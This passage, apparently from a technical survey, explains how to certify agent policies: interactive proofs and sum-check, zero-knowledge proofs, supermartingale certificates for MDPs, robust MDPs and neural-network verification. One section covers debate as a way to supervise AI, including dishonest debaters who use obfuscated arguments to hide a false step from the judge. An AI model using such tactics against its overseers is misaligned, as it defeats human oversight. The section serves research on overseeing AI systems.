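A checker can avoid the limits on short certificates by asking random questions. In an *interactive proof*, a program called the *prover* tries to convince another program, the *verifier*, that a claim is true. The prover may be dishonest and has unlimited computing time, but the verifier must finish in polynomial time. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, while any prover has only a small probability of convincing it of a false one. The verifier can therefore check that a winning strategy exists, with only a small probability of error, without reading the strategy.

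### Turning a formula into a polynomial

Take the two-variable game again, in which the agent sees $a$ and has to make $x$ differ from it. The claim is that $\forall a\,\exists x : (a\lor x)\land(\lnot a\lor\lnot x)$ is true. *Arithmetisation* writes true as 1 and false as 0. "Not $u$" becomes $1-u$, "$u$ and $v$" becomes $uv$, and "$u$ or $v$" becomes $1-(1-u)(1-v)$. The formula turns into

$$P(a,x)=\bigl(1-(1-a)(1-x)\bigr)(1-ax).$$

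"For all" means that both cases hold, so it becomes a product. "There exists" means that at least one does, so it becomes an "or". The agent can win exactly if

$$\prod_{a\in\{0,1\}}\Bigl[1-\bigl(1-P(a,0)\bigr)\bigl(1-P(a,1)\bigr)\Bigr]=1.$$

Anyone can work this out by hand, but the number of cases doubles with each additional variable. The *sum-check protocol* handles one variable at a time and also evaluates $P$ at numbers other than 0 and 1. It was designed for sums but works for these expressions too. All calculations are modulo a large prime $p$, so the numbers stay short.

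1. The prover sends $g(a)=1-a+a^2$ and claims that this is the expression in square brackets. The verifier computes $g(0)\,g(1)=1$, as required.
2. To test whether $g$ is the right polynomial, the verifier picks a random value for $a$, say 3. Since $g(3)=7$, the prover must now show that the bracket equals 7 at $a=3$.
3. The prover sends $h(x)=(3-2x)(1-3x)$ and claims that this is $P(3,x)$. The verifier computes $h(0)=3$ and $h(1)=-2$, and $1-(1-3)(1+2)$ is indeed 7.
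4. The verifier picks a random value for $x$, say 5, and finds $h(5)=98$. It then computes $P(3,5)$ from the original formula, also gets 98, and accepts.

### Why a false claim fails

Now suppose the agent has to move first. The claim $\exists x\,\forall a$ is false, but a dishonest prover asserts it anyway. The correct first polynomial is $P(0,x)\,P(1,x)=x-x^2$. Sending it would reveal that the claim is false, because it is 0 at both $x=0$ and $x=1$, so the prover has to send something else, such as the constant 1. The two polynomials agree only where $x-x^2=1$, which has at most two solutions modulo a prime. If the verifier picks $x=2$, the correct value is $-2$, but the prover has committed to 1.

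The prover's next polynomial must then also be wrong, and it can agree with the correct one at no more than two points. Finally, the verifier compares the prover's polynomial with the formula at a random point. A false claim passes both rounds with probability at most $4/p$. For $p=2^{61}-1$, a prime that fits in a 64-bit word, this is less than 2 in a billion billion.

The questions have to be unpredictable. A prover that knew the verifier would pick $x=2$ could send $4-3x$, which passes the first check because it equals 1 at $x=1$, and also equals the correct value, $-2$, at $x=2$. The prover could then answer every later question honestly, and the verifier would accept a false claim. A recording of the conversation would not convince outsiders, since the two sides could have agreed on the questions beforehand. Cryptographers often compute the questions from the prover's own messages with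 a hash function. This produces a certificate that anyone can check later, but it is reliable only against provers with limited computing power.

Random questions work because polynomials magnify small differences. The truth tables of a formula with no solution and a formula with exactly one differ in a single row, which random sampling would almost never find. An error-correcting code stores data so that the encodings of any two different inputs differ in many places, and low-degree polynomials do the same. Meir's *IP = PSPACE using Error Correcting Codes* proves the main theorem about interactive proofs using general codes instead of polynomials, which confirms that this is the property that matters.

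### Keeping the polynomials short

Each quantifier multiplies two copies of what follows it, which can double the degree of the polynomial. After 30 quantifiers the degree could exceed a billion, and the prover's messages would be too long for the verifier to read. Since $a^2=a$ when $a$ is 0 or 1, replacing $1-a+a^2$ with the constant 1 lowers the degree without changing the game. But the two polynomials differ at other points, such as $a=3$, where $1-a+a^2$ is 7, so the verifier needs an extra round to check a claim about the reduced polynomial against the unreduced one. Suppose the prover has claimed that the reduced polynomial equals 1 at $a=5$. The prover now sends the unreduced polynomial $g$. The verifier draws the straight line through $g(0)=1$ and $g(1)=1$, confirms that the line has the value 1 at $a=5$, and picks a new random point at which to test $g$ itself.

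Running one such round for each remaining variable after every quantifier keeps the messages short, and the number of rounds grows only with the square of the number of variables. So every true QBF has an interactive proof. Since QBFs are among the hardest problems in PSPACE, every claim in PSPACE has one too. Conversely, a program with polynomial memory can go through all possible conversations one by one and compute the best prover's chance of success. The class of claims with interactive proofs, called IP, therefore equals PSPACE. Adi Shamir proved this around 1990, building on the sum-check protocol of Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan.

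### A prover built on decision diagrams

The prover in the original proof goes through every assignment, so it takes exponential time even on formulas that a solver decides immediately. *Making IP=PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) shows that a solver based on binary decision diagrams already does most of the computation the prover needs. A diagram for the two-variable game tests $a$ and then $x$, and its polynomial is $(1-a)x+a(1-x)$. Each node of a larger diagram combines the polynomials of its two branches in the same way. Evaluating the polynomial at any point therefore takes time proportional to the number of nodes, which can be far smaller than the number of assignments.

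The protocol also asks about products that it has reduced in some variables but not yet in others. Couillard and colleagues found that these are the intermediate stages of the standard procedure for joining two diagrams, if the procedure works through the diagrams level by level. The solver only has to record those stages.

Czerner, Couillard and colleagues tested their solver, blic, on 172 false formulas from a 2022 competition, with a limit of ten minutes each. It solved 96. CAQE solved 98 without producing certificates, while PGBDDQ and DepQBF solved 91 and 87 with certificates. Answering the verifier's questions took about 2.8 times as long as computing the diagrams. The probability of accepting a wrong answer was at most about one in 800 million, and running the verifier a second time squares that probability. In slides for a talk on the work (2023), they report that their verifier was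 250 times faster in the median case than the other solvers' checkers.

The advantage was largest on a game of placing dominoes in a line. PGBDDQ also uses decision diagrams, but it writes out a conventional proof. The table covers the formulas that are true:

| Size of the game | Solving: blic | Solving: PGBDDQ | Data: blic | Data: PGBDDQ | Checking: blic | Checking: PGBDDQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
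| 10 | 0.03 s | 3.7 s | 1.2 MiB | 8.5 MiB | 0.01 s | 3.8 s |
| 25 | 1.6 s | 261 s | 24 MiB | 567 MiB | 0.14 s | 239 s |
| 40 | 25 s | 4,864 s | 132 MiB | 7,465 MiB | 0.95 s | 5,141 s |

Part of the gap arises because PGBDDQ and its checker are written in Python and blic in C++. But the ratio of checking times also grows with the size of the game, from 380 to about 5,400, which a slower language wouldn't explain. Couillard and colleagues left out the competition's main track, whose formulas have so many variables that solvers based on diagrams do badly on them. The method has the same weakness, since the prover can only answer questions about diagrams it has built.

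The verifier's side of the protocol takes about 400 lines of code, far fewer than Philipp's proof checkers take. The protocol can also count satisfying assignments, because the diagram's polynomial at $a=x=\tfrac12$ equals the share of assignments that satisfy the formula. In the two-variable game, that share is one half. For a fixed policy in a finite game, the same calculation gives the share of environment responses that the policy withstands.

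Czerner and colleagues also consider a verifier that can reset the prover between questions so that it forgets the earlier ones. This is like questioning several provers who can't talk to each other, and it extends the method from PSPACE to NEXPTIME. Such a verifier could in principle check that a dependency QBF is true, for example one stating that a team of agents with separate sensors has a joint strategy.

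### Provers with little extra work

Couillard and colleagues tied the prover's effort to one solving method. Theorists have tried to do the same for computations in general. For a program that runs for $T$ steps with $S$ bits of memory, the prover's running time in the original protocol grows at least as fast as $2^{S\log S}$, up to a constant in the exponent, even when $T$ is far smaller. In a *doubly efficient* proof, the prover's time is polynomial in $T$ and the verifier's is much less than $T$.

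The prover can start by listing some of the program's intermediate states, which splits one long claim into many short ones of the form "this state leads to that state". If the result is wrong, at least one short claim is false, but a random sample would probably miss it if it is the only one. *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (Berger, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) and *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) both make the prover send checksums and answer further questions about them. A single false claim then leads to errors in many places, so a small sample is likely to find one. The verifier keeps only the sample and repeats the procedure with shorter claims.

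Berger and colleagues showed how a polynomial-time verifier can check computations that use polynomial memory and take up to $n^{O(\sqrt{\log n/\log\log n})}$ steps, where $n$ is the input length. Chen and colleagues raised this limit to $n^{O(\log n)}$ with a simpler protocol. Solving a hard game typically takes exponential time, which exceeds both limits. Chen and colleagues' more general theorem still applies, but the verifier's time then depends on $2^{\sqrt{\log T}}$, where $T$ is the number of steps needed to solve the game. If solving takes $2^{100}$ steps, this factor is $2^{10}$, or about a thousand. These bounds only describe how running time grows, and neither paper's main result comes with an implementation to compare with blic for speed.

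### Proofs that hide the strategy

Sometimes the owner of a strategy wants to prove that it works without revealing it. *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* (Karthikeyan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a company that sells plans which reach a goal from any starting state. The client wants proof before paying, but would no longer need to pay after seeing the plan. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces the verifier that a claim is true and reveals nothing else.

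Karthikeyan and colleagues considered the sum-check protocol too computationally demanding for this purpose and built two protocols on ordinary certificates instead. In the first, the prover *commits* to every clause of a Q-resolution proof, which hides the clauses from the verifier and prevents the prover from changing them later. The two programs then check each step of the proof by arithmetic on the committed values. Each clause becomes a polynomial whose roots are code numbers for its parts. In the even-number game, for example, one step deleted $\lnot x_1$ from $\lnot x_0\lor y\lor\lnot x_1$. The polynomial of the longer clause must equal that of the shorter one multiplied by $(X-c)$, where $c$ is the code number of $\lnot x_1$. The code numbers also include each variable's position in the prefix, which the verifier needs to confirm that the deletion was allowed.

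In the second protocol, the prover commits to the functions of a winning strategy, and the two programs run the usual checks for such functions on the committed values.

Karthikeyan and colleagues tested both protocols on false formulas from a 2007 competition, so the winning strategies belonged to the "for all" player. The first protocol verified 328 of 351 formulas and the second verified 283 of 322. The remaining attempts ran out of memory on machines with 512 gigabytes. About 72 per cent of formulas took less than 100 seconds with the first protocol, and about 82 per cent did with the second. These shares exclude formulas for which no solver had produced a certificate in time or whose certificate exceeded 25 megabytes. Neither protocol was always faster. One formula took 32 seconds with the first and about 2,000 with the second, while another took about 4,000 seconds with the first and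 22 with the second. On planning problems with stacked blocks, the first protocol handled plans of up to four steps and the second handled up to three.

The work these protocols require grows roughly in proportion to the size of the hidden proof, so they conceal a certificate without making it easier to check. They also reveal upper bounds on its size, such as the maximum number of proof steps or of gates in the strategy's circuit. The prover can hide the true size by adding useless steps, but the protocol then takes longer to run.

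### From some strategy to the deployed policy

A proof that a winning strategy exists does not show that the deployed policy is a winning one. In the two-variable game, the verifier can be almost certain that $\forall a\,\exists x$ is true while the agent in use plays $x=a$ and loses every time. A zero-knowledge proof that the prover knows a winning strategy doesn't solve this problem, because the prover may know one policy and deploy another.

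Certifying the agent itself requires substituting its policy $\pi$ into the formula and questioning the prover about $\forall a\;\varphi(a,\pi(a))$. The verifier therefore needs the policy's circuit, or at least a commitment to it, as well as evidence that the running system uses that circuit.

The verifier can instead question the prover during play. Before each action, it requires a proof that the agent can still win from the resulting position, and blocks the action if the proof fails. In a finite game, this guarantees a win except with a small probability of error, which accumulates with each move. Nobody has to write down the whole strategy, so the method could work even where every winning strategy is too large to store. But the prover has to be available throughout the run and solve a new problem at every move.

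### Debate between two provers

A second prover with opposite interests can replace the random questions. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 in *AI safety via debate*, as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge with limited time decides who wins. For a QBF, one debater sets the "there exists" variables and the other sets the "for all" variables. The judge then only has to evaluate the formula with the values they chose. If both debaters play perfectly, the one defending the truth wins. Irving and colleagues concluded that debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE, whereas a judge who reads only one side's argument is limited to NP.

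In an interactive proof, the verifier rejects a false claim whatever the prover does, but in a debate a false claim loses only if the opponent finds the refutation, which is why debate needs the condition of optimal play. Take the false claim $\exists x\,\forall a$ again, and suppose that its defender plays $x=0$. The opponent has to answer $a=0$. If it plays $a=1$, the false claim wins. A debate about whether a policy is safe is therefore like a single test, because it exposes an unsafe policy only if the opponent finds a failure, though the opponent may be very good at finding one.

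Finding the best move in a long game may also take exponential time. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras responded in 2023 with *doubly-efficient debate*, in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many. For example, two debaters might disagree about the result of a computation with 1,048,576 steps. The judge asks both for the state at the halfway point. If their answers agree, the mistake is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. Twenty such questions narrow the dispute to a single step, which the judge checks. The honest debater only has to run the computation. The method doesn't help if no one can run the computation in a reasonable time, as when the question is who wins an unsolved game.

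Beth Barnes and Christiano described a harder case in 2020, called *obfuscated arguments*. Suppose a quick test has shown that a very large number is not prime, but nobody can find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors and divides the argument into a million parts, each covering one range of possible factors. At least one part must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed that the opponent assign a probability to each part instead of having to identify the false one. They prove that the honest debater can then win with about as much computation as the other side uses. The proof requires that tiny changes in these probabilities don't change the conclusion, a condition that some correct arguments fail.

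The other main objection is that the judge may be wrong. The theorems assume that the judge answers the last, simple question correctly, but people have biases and can be persuaded of false things. This problem disappears when the specification is a formula, because a program can be the judge, but it remains when the question is whether people would approve of an outcome. Doubly-efficient debate needs only a few human judgements per dispute, so people can spend more time on each, and a majority vote removes random errors, though not errors that all the judges share.

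Imperfect judges can still benefit from debate. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about texts that the judges couldn't read. Human judges answered 88 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 60 per cent without a debate, and language-model judges answered 76 per cent correctly, compared with 48 per cent. These are averages over a fixed set of questions, and the human judges still got about one in eight wrong.

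## Environments with chance and uncertain probabilities

In an interactive proof, chance affects only the checking, not the game itself. Many real environments involve chance because wheels slip, messages go missing and parts fail. Often no policy can guarantee success in every run, so the guarantee becomes a bound on the probability of success or on an average such as the expected cost.

The standard model for one agent facing chance is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It lists the states and the actions available in each. For every state and action, it gives the probability of each possible next state, which doesn't depend on the earlier history. A *stochastic game* also has an opponent, who chooses the action in some of the states. For a policy $\pi$, the claim to certify is now

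$$\forall e\in E:\;\Pr\nolimits^{\pi,e}(\text{the run satisfies }\varphi)\;\geq\;\lambda.$$

The guarantee is that the policy meets the specification with probability at least $\lambda$, whatever the environment does. Even $\lambda=1$ does not ensure that every run succeeds, since a cup that a robot keeps trying to pick up could slip every time.

### The supermartingale rule

Suppose the designer has fixed the policy, so that only chance and the environment's choices remain. A *supermartingale* certificate assigns a number $V(s)$ to every state, and the checker tests three conditions:

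- $V(s)$ is never negative.
- $V(s)$ is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From every other state $s$, the expected value of $V$ after the next step is at most $V(s)$, whatever the environment chooses.

If all three conditions hold, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from $s_0$ is at most $V(s_0)$. Suppose each run stops as soon as it reaches an unsafe state. The average of $V$ over all runs then starts at $V(s_0)$ and never rises. The runs that have failed contribute at least their total probability to this average, since $V\geq 1$ in unsafe states, and the others contribute at least 0. So the probability of having failed is at most $V(s_0)$, however many steps have passed.

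Take a token on a line from 0 to 10. Position 0 is safe and ends the run, and position 10 is unsafe. At each step the environment picks a probability $p$ of at most 0.4, and the token moves up one place with probability $p$ and down one place otherwise. The certificate is

$$V(i)=\frac{1.5^{\,i}-1}{1.5^{10}-1}.$$

$V$ grows with $i$, so the environment's worst choice is always $p=0.4$. The expected value then stays exactly the same, because

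$$0.4\cdot 1.5^{\,i+1}+0.6\cdot 1.5^{\,i-1}=1.5^{\,i},$$

and any smaller $p$ makes it fall. Since $V(0)=0$ and $V(10)=1$, the certificate passes. From position 3, the probability of failure is at most $V(3)=2.375/56.67$, or about 4.2 per cent. The environment may watch the token and change $p$ at every step without raising the risk above this figure. It reaches the figure exactly by always picking 0.4. Absolute safety is impossible here, since seven upward steps in a row have a probability of about 0.16 per cent.

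The simpler function $V(i)=i/10$ also passes, but it gives a weaker bound of 30 per cent. This bound holds for every $p$ up to 0.5, and an environment that always picks 0.5 causes failure in 30 per cent of runs. If the true limit on $p$ is 0.5 instead of 0.4, the risk can therefore be seven times the first certificate's bound.

A similar rule applies to expected costs. At each step, the value must fall on average by at least the cost of that step. If every step of the walk costs 1, the function $W(i)=5i$ works, because with $p\leq 0.4$ the token moves down by at least 0.2 places per step on average, so $W$ falls by at least 1. A run from position 3 therefore takes at most 15 steps on average.

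### Formally checked certificates

*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) gives certificates for upper and lower bounds in every finite MDP. The supermartingale rule provides the upper bounds. Designers need lower bounds when the agent should reach the states in question. Reversing the rule's inequality is not enough to prove a lower bound, because in a state outside the goal that leads only back to itself, the value 1 satisfies the reversed condition even though the run never reaches the goal.

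The missing ingredient is a ranking function, as in reachability games. Suppose the environment has two options in state $s$, as in an example from Chatterjee and colleagues. One leads straight to the goal. The other leads with equal probability to the goal, to a dead end or back to $s$. The value $\tfrac12$ passes the reversed test because the worse option gives

$$\tfrac13\cdot 1+\tfrac13\cdot 0+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac12.$$

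The certificate also gives $s$ rank 1, the goal rank 0 and the dead end infinite rank. Under either option, some outcome leads from $s$ to a state of lower rank, which rules out an endless loop with no chance of success. The checker requires a finite rank wherever the certificate claims a positive probability of reaching the goal. If the agent still has choices, a ranking function may only use actions that keep the expected value from falling. Upper bounds on expected cost also need ranks, because an agent could otherwise circle forever through zero-cost states.

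Rounding can invalidate a certificate. With four decimal places, the walk has $V(2)=0.0221$, $V(3)=0.0419$ and $V(4)=0.0717$. The expected value after a step from position 3 is then 0.04194, slightly more than 0.0419, so the checker rejects the certificate. Model checkers for MDPs mostly use rounded arithmetic because exact fractions can become very long. Chatterjee and colleagues let the solver use rounded numbers but check its output with exact fractions. To produce certificates that pass this check, they round in the safe direction during the computation, or mix each new set of values with the previous one so that the inequalities hold with a margin. Both methods can slow the computation.

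They proved the certificates sound in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and used it to generate a verified certificate checker. They also added certificates to Storm, a widely used probabilistic model checker, and used them to certify reference results for a standard collection of benchmarks. Checking the certificates exposed bugs in these additions during development.

### Certificates that leave the agent a choice

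A certificate for a stochastic game can cover many policies at once. Baier and colleagues illustrate this with the factory robot from their work on strategy templates. The robot starts at location 1 or 2, with equal probability, and has to reach the factory by a safe path or by a risky one, where it gets stuck forever with probability 0.5. Their certificate gives both locations the value 0.25, the factory 0 and the stuck state 1. If the robot takes the risky path with probability $q$, the expected next value is $0.5q$, which is at most 0.25 when $q\leq 0.5$. Every policy within this limit avoids getting stuck with probability at least 0.75.

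The robot can check the limit at its current location without knowing what it would have done elsewhere, so it can choose $q$ during the run, for instance to save time when a delivery is urgent. With such a local rule, however, no single certificate covers every good policy. A robot that always takes the risky path from location 1 and never from location 2 also succeeds with probability 0.75, but it needs a certificate with the values 0.5 and 0. A certificate that gave every state the value 1 would permit every policy but provide no guarantee.

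Baier and colleagues combine these certificates with strategy templates to handle tasks that never end. The certificate bounds the probability of leaving a region, and the template ensures that a run that stays in the region satisfies the specification with probability 1. The combination, which they call an *actionable strategy certificate*, can turn requirements about infinite behaviour into simple rules for each decision. For example, if the option of maintenance keeps coming up and the robot chooses it each time with at least some fixed positive probability, it will almost surely do maintenance infinitely often.

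The method starts from one winning policy and generalises it. Generalising it took between a few seconds and about a minute on six case studies with 257 to 34,645 states, excluding the search for the initial policy. For specifications beyond reaching a goal, the initial policy came from reinforcement learning and was not always optimal.

In another experiment, a robot and a human shared a hallway, and the robot could measure how much wear each move would cause. The original policy succeeded with a probability of about 0.86. By choosing the gentlest moves that the certificate allowed, the robot reduced wear by 40 per cent without lowering the guaranteed probability of success. This reduction is an average over 2,000 simulated runs in which the human moved at random, so it could be smaller with a different human. The guarantee holds for any human behaviour that the model allows.

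### Sets of possible probabilities

Designers seldom know the exact probabilities. An *interval MDP* gives each probability a range, and the environment class contains every MDP whose probabilities lie within the ranges. A *robust MDP* allows other sets of probabilities too. Researchers call the imaginary opponent who picks from the set "nature". The supermartingale rule still applies if its third condition holds for all probabilities nature may pick, as it did in the walk.

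With intervals, the worst case at a single state is easy to compute. Suppose an action has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Bound on later failure | Allowed probability | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2–0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2–0.6 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1–0.4 | 0.1 |

Nature first gives every outcome its minimum probability, which uses 0.5 in total. It then gives as much of the rest as possible to A, and what remains to B. The bound for the state is $0.6\cdot0.9+0.3\cdot0.5+0.1\cdot0.1=0.70$.

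Repeating this calculation state by state gives the right answer only if nature's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in other states. This independence is called *rectangularity*. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) distinguishes two versions. In an *sa-rectangular* set, nature chooses separately for each state-action pair. In an *s-rectangular* set, it chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may depend on each other.

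Both versions permit a *Bellman equation*, which computes the value of each state from the values of its possible successors. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, only rectangular sets permit an equation that works for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors (which determine how much later rewards count). A particular problem with a non-rectangular set may still be easy, but no general method of this kind exists for such sets.

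Real uncertainties often violate the rectangularity assumption. Suppose a drone flying out and back in an unknown wind completes the outward leg with probability $\theta$ and the return leg with probability $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0.2 and 0.8. The wind that helps on one leg hinders on the other, so the drone completes both with a probability of at least $0.2\cdot0.8=0.16$. A rectangular model assumes the worst wind on each leg separately and gives only $0.2\cdot0.2=0.04$. The lower figure is still a valid guarantee but, as with any overly large environment class, may rule out a good policy. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes the general trade-off, in which weaker independence assumptions give less pessimistic values but make the problems harder to solve.

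### When nature makes its choice

Nature may fix its probabilities once, before the run (*static* uncertainty), or choose them again at every visit to a state (*dynamic* uncertainty). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a survey, credits Garud Iyengar with proving that the best guaranteed reward is the same in both cases if the set is sa-rectangular. In the walk, the worst choice at each position is 0.4 every time, so letting nature change its choice does not lower the guaranteed reward.

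The difference reappears when the specification refers to the past. Suppose a machine shows a green light with an unknown probability $\theta$ between 0.2 and 0.8, and a red light otherwise. The specification requires green on the first try and red on the second. If $\theta$ is fixed, the probability of satisfying the specification is $\theta(1-\theta)$, which is at least 0.16. If nature can choose $\theta$ again after the first try, the minimum falls to 0.04. A solver has to track whether the first light was green, so it splits the machine's single state into two. A rectangular model then treats the probabilities in the two copies as independent, even if the real machine never changes.

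A fixed environment also lets the agent learn from earlier attempts. If a key is behind one of two doors, an agent with memory can open the left door and, if it finds nothing, the right one. This always works if the key stays in place, but an environment that can move the key before each attempt can defeat the plan every time. If the agent has only one attempt, always opening the same door fails in one of the two possible environments, while choosing a door by a fair coin toss succeeds with probability one half in both. Policies for a fixed but unknown environment may therefore need memory or randomness, which an agent would not need to reach a goal in a single known MDP.

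### One policy for a list of environments

Sometimes the designer can list the possible environments, for example one for each position of the key. Such a list lacks the independence that makes interval models easy to solve. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, by Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, cites a proof that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard even for two fully known environments.

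SMPMC, the tool by Heck and colleagues that solved the beetle's grid, combines a satisfiability solver with the model checker Storm. The solver fixes the policy one choice at a time, and Storm tests whether the remaining choices can still lead to success. In this test, the beetle may move in a different direction on each tile whose colour has no direction yet. If it still fails, no completion of the policy can work. For example, going north on yellow, south on red and west on blue fails. The beetle never reaches a red tile with these directions, so SMPMC excludes every policy that goes north on yellow and west on blue, whatever it does on red. When a complete policy fails in one of the listed environments, SMPMC adds that environment as a counterexample and searches again.

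Heck and colleagues gave each tool 30 minutes per problem on one processor core:

| Task | Problems | Solved by SMPMC | Solved by best other tool | Solved only by SMPMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decision tree for several environments | 112 | 77 | 24 | 53 |
| Limited policy size or cost, one environment | 72 | 54 | 54 | 1 |
| Several environments, no such limit | 82 | 43 | 43 | 16 |
| One environment, no such limit | 106 | 88 | 86 | 5 |

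SMPMC solved 262 of the 372 problems, including 75 that no other tool solved. Most of the 75 come from the first row, where the only competitor was a simple baseline that Heck and colleagues wrote because no existing tool handled the task. On problems with several environments and no limit on the policy, SMPMC and the established tool PAYNT each solved 16 that the other didn't.

One easily understood policy is for an agent that has to collect four rocks on a six-by-six grid without knowing where they are. Earlier researchers knew that a single policy could succeed for every arrangement, but their algorithm couldn't find one. SMPMC found one, a decision tree with only five nodes. The agent slips to its left in 10 per cent of moves, and the policy uses these slips to move it in a spiral that eventually covers every cell, so it collects the rocks wherever they are.

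A policy like this can have a separate certificate, of the kind Chatterjee and colleagues check, for each environment on the list. To verify an answer that no policy exists, a checker would need a certificate for each of Storm's bounds and a record of every step in which the solver discarded candidates.

### Environments known only from samples

If there are too many environments to list, the designer can sample them. Suppose the token in the walk has a fixed but unknown probability of moving up, and 350 of 1,000 observed steps went up. A 99 per cent confidence interval for this probability is about 0.31 to 0.39. The whole interval is below 0.4, so the earlier certificate applies, but the 4.2 per cent bound now holds with 99 per cent confidence instead of certainty.

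Schnitzer, Abate and Parker handle probabilities that themselves vary from one environment to the next, as when a drone faces different winds each day. They learn an interval MDP from observed runs for each environment in their training and verification sets. To train a policy, they can merge the intervals of the training environments, so that ranges of 0.1–0.2 and 0.3–0.4 become 0.1–0.4, and compute the best policy for the merged model. Merging allows combinations of probabilities that never occur together, so the policy may be too cautious. Alternatively, they can use reinforcement learning to train a policy for the worst sampled environment. The guarantee holds for either method because it comes only from the verification set.

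The drone example used 300 environments for training and 300 for verification, with up to a million runs in each. With 99 per cent confidence, in all but 2.7 per cent of environments the policy has at least a 71 per cent chance of reaching its target without crashing. This implies at least a 69 per cent chance of success in a randomly drawn environment. When the policy was tested in 1,000 fresh environments, it fell short of 71 per cent in only 0.3 per cent of them, so the 2.7 per cent bound was cautious.

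Sampling alone accounts for a little over half of the 2.7 per cent. If the designers could measure the policy's performance in each environment exactly, 300 environments would give a bound $\varepsilon$ with

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{300}=0.01,$$

which is about 1.5 per cent. The rest allows for the possibility that some of the learned intervals miss the true probabilities. Designers can also ignore the worst few environments in order to promise better performance elsewhere. Leaving out the worst five raises the bound on the risk to 5.2 per cent, and leaving out ten raises it to 7.5 per cent.

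*Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) had derived similar guarantees by counting the sampled environments whose removal would change the solution. That method needed exact knowledge of every sampled environment, whereas Schnitzer and colleagues use observed runs. Their risk calculation depends only on the number of verification environments and the chosen confidence levels, not on the size of the model. Larger interval models still take longer to learn and solve, and the largest model the team tested had 80,980 states.

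These guarantees cover only environments drawn in the same way as the samples. If the designers sampled the wind only in summer, the 2.7 per cent figure does not apply to winter.

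## Neural-network policies

The interval models of the previous section have finitely many states, so a checker can go through them one by one. A neural network that controls a drone reads measurements from a continuous range. Testing only ten values for each of twelve measurements means checking a trillion combinations, and the network may still behave differently at the values in between.

Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output it if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we know which units have positive sums, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But 300 units can have up to $2^{300}$ such patterns, or about $2\times10^{90}$, which is too many to check one by one. Verifiers therefore compute bounds that hold for a whole region of inputs at once.

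### Bounding the output over a region

Take a water tank whose level $s$ is measured from a target level. The tank overflows above 2 and runs dry below −2. In each step, between 0 and 2 units of water flow in, which the policy can't control. The policy sets the outflow $y$ with two hidden units:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,s+1),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,s-1),\qquad y=h_1-h_2.$$

The valve can only deliver outflows from 0 to 2, so the first task is to prove that $y$ stays in this range for every level from −2 to 2.

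*Interval bounds* follow the smallest and largest possible values through the network. Since $s+1$ lies between −1 and 3, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 3. Since $s-1$ lies between −3 and 1, $h_2$ lies between 0 and 1. So $y$ lies between −1 and 3. This range is too wide because the calculation allows $h_1=0$ together with $h_2=1$, although $h_1=0$ requires a level of −1 or lower and $h_2=1$ requires a level of 2.

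*Linear bounds* keep track of $s$. Over the whole region, $h_1$ is never above the line $\tfrac34(s+2)$, which joins its values at the two ends, and $h_2$ is never below the line $\tfrac34(s-1)$. Therefore

$$y\;\leq\;\tfrac34(s+2)-\tfrac34(s-1)\;=\;2.25.$$

The same argument with slopes of $\tfrac14$ gives $y\geq-0.25$. This is closer, but still not a proof.

The last step is to split the region at $s=0$. In the lower half, $h_2$ is 0 and $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1, so $y$ also lies between 0 and 1. In the upper half, $h_1$ equals $s+1$ exactly. Since $h_2$ is at least $s-1$ there, $y\leq2$, and since $h_2$ is at most $s/2$, $y\geq1+s/2\geq1$. So $y$ stays between 0 and 2 over the whole region. The two regions and their lines form a certificate. A checker only has to confirm that the regions cover all levels and that the arithmetic is right.

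*Branch-and-bound* automates this procedure. It computes bounds, splits every region where they are inconclusive, and repeats until it has proved the property or found an input that violates it. It can split the range of an input, as here, or split on whether a hidden unit is on or off. The best tools at the yearly competition for neural-network verifiers now all work roughly this way, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, runs on graphics processors and adjusts the slopes of the lines to make the bounds as tight as possible.

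The number of pieces can grow exponentially. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that the underlying problem is NP-hard, so probably no method avoids this growth in every case. Each added input also multiplies the number of regions. If each input range needs ten pieces, two inputs give 100 regions, six give a million and twelve give a trillion.

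### From one decision to a whole run

Bounds on a network's output apply to one decision at a time. In an example from Marzari and colleagues, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, and the verifier proves that the robot never chooses "forward" for any sensor reading within the noise limits. The robot may still collide later, because a series of acceptable moves can lead to a position with no safe move.

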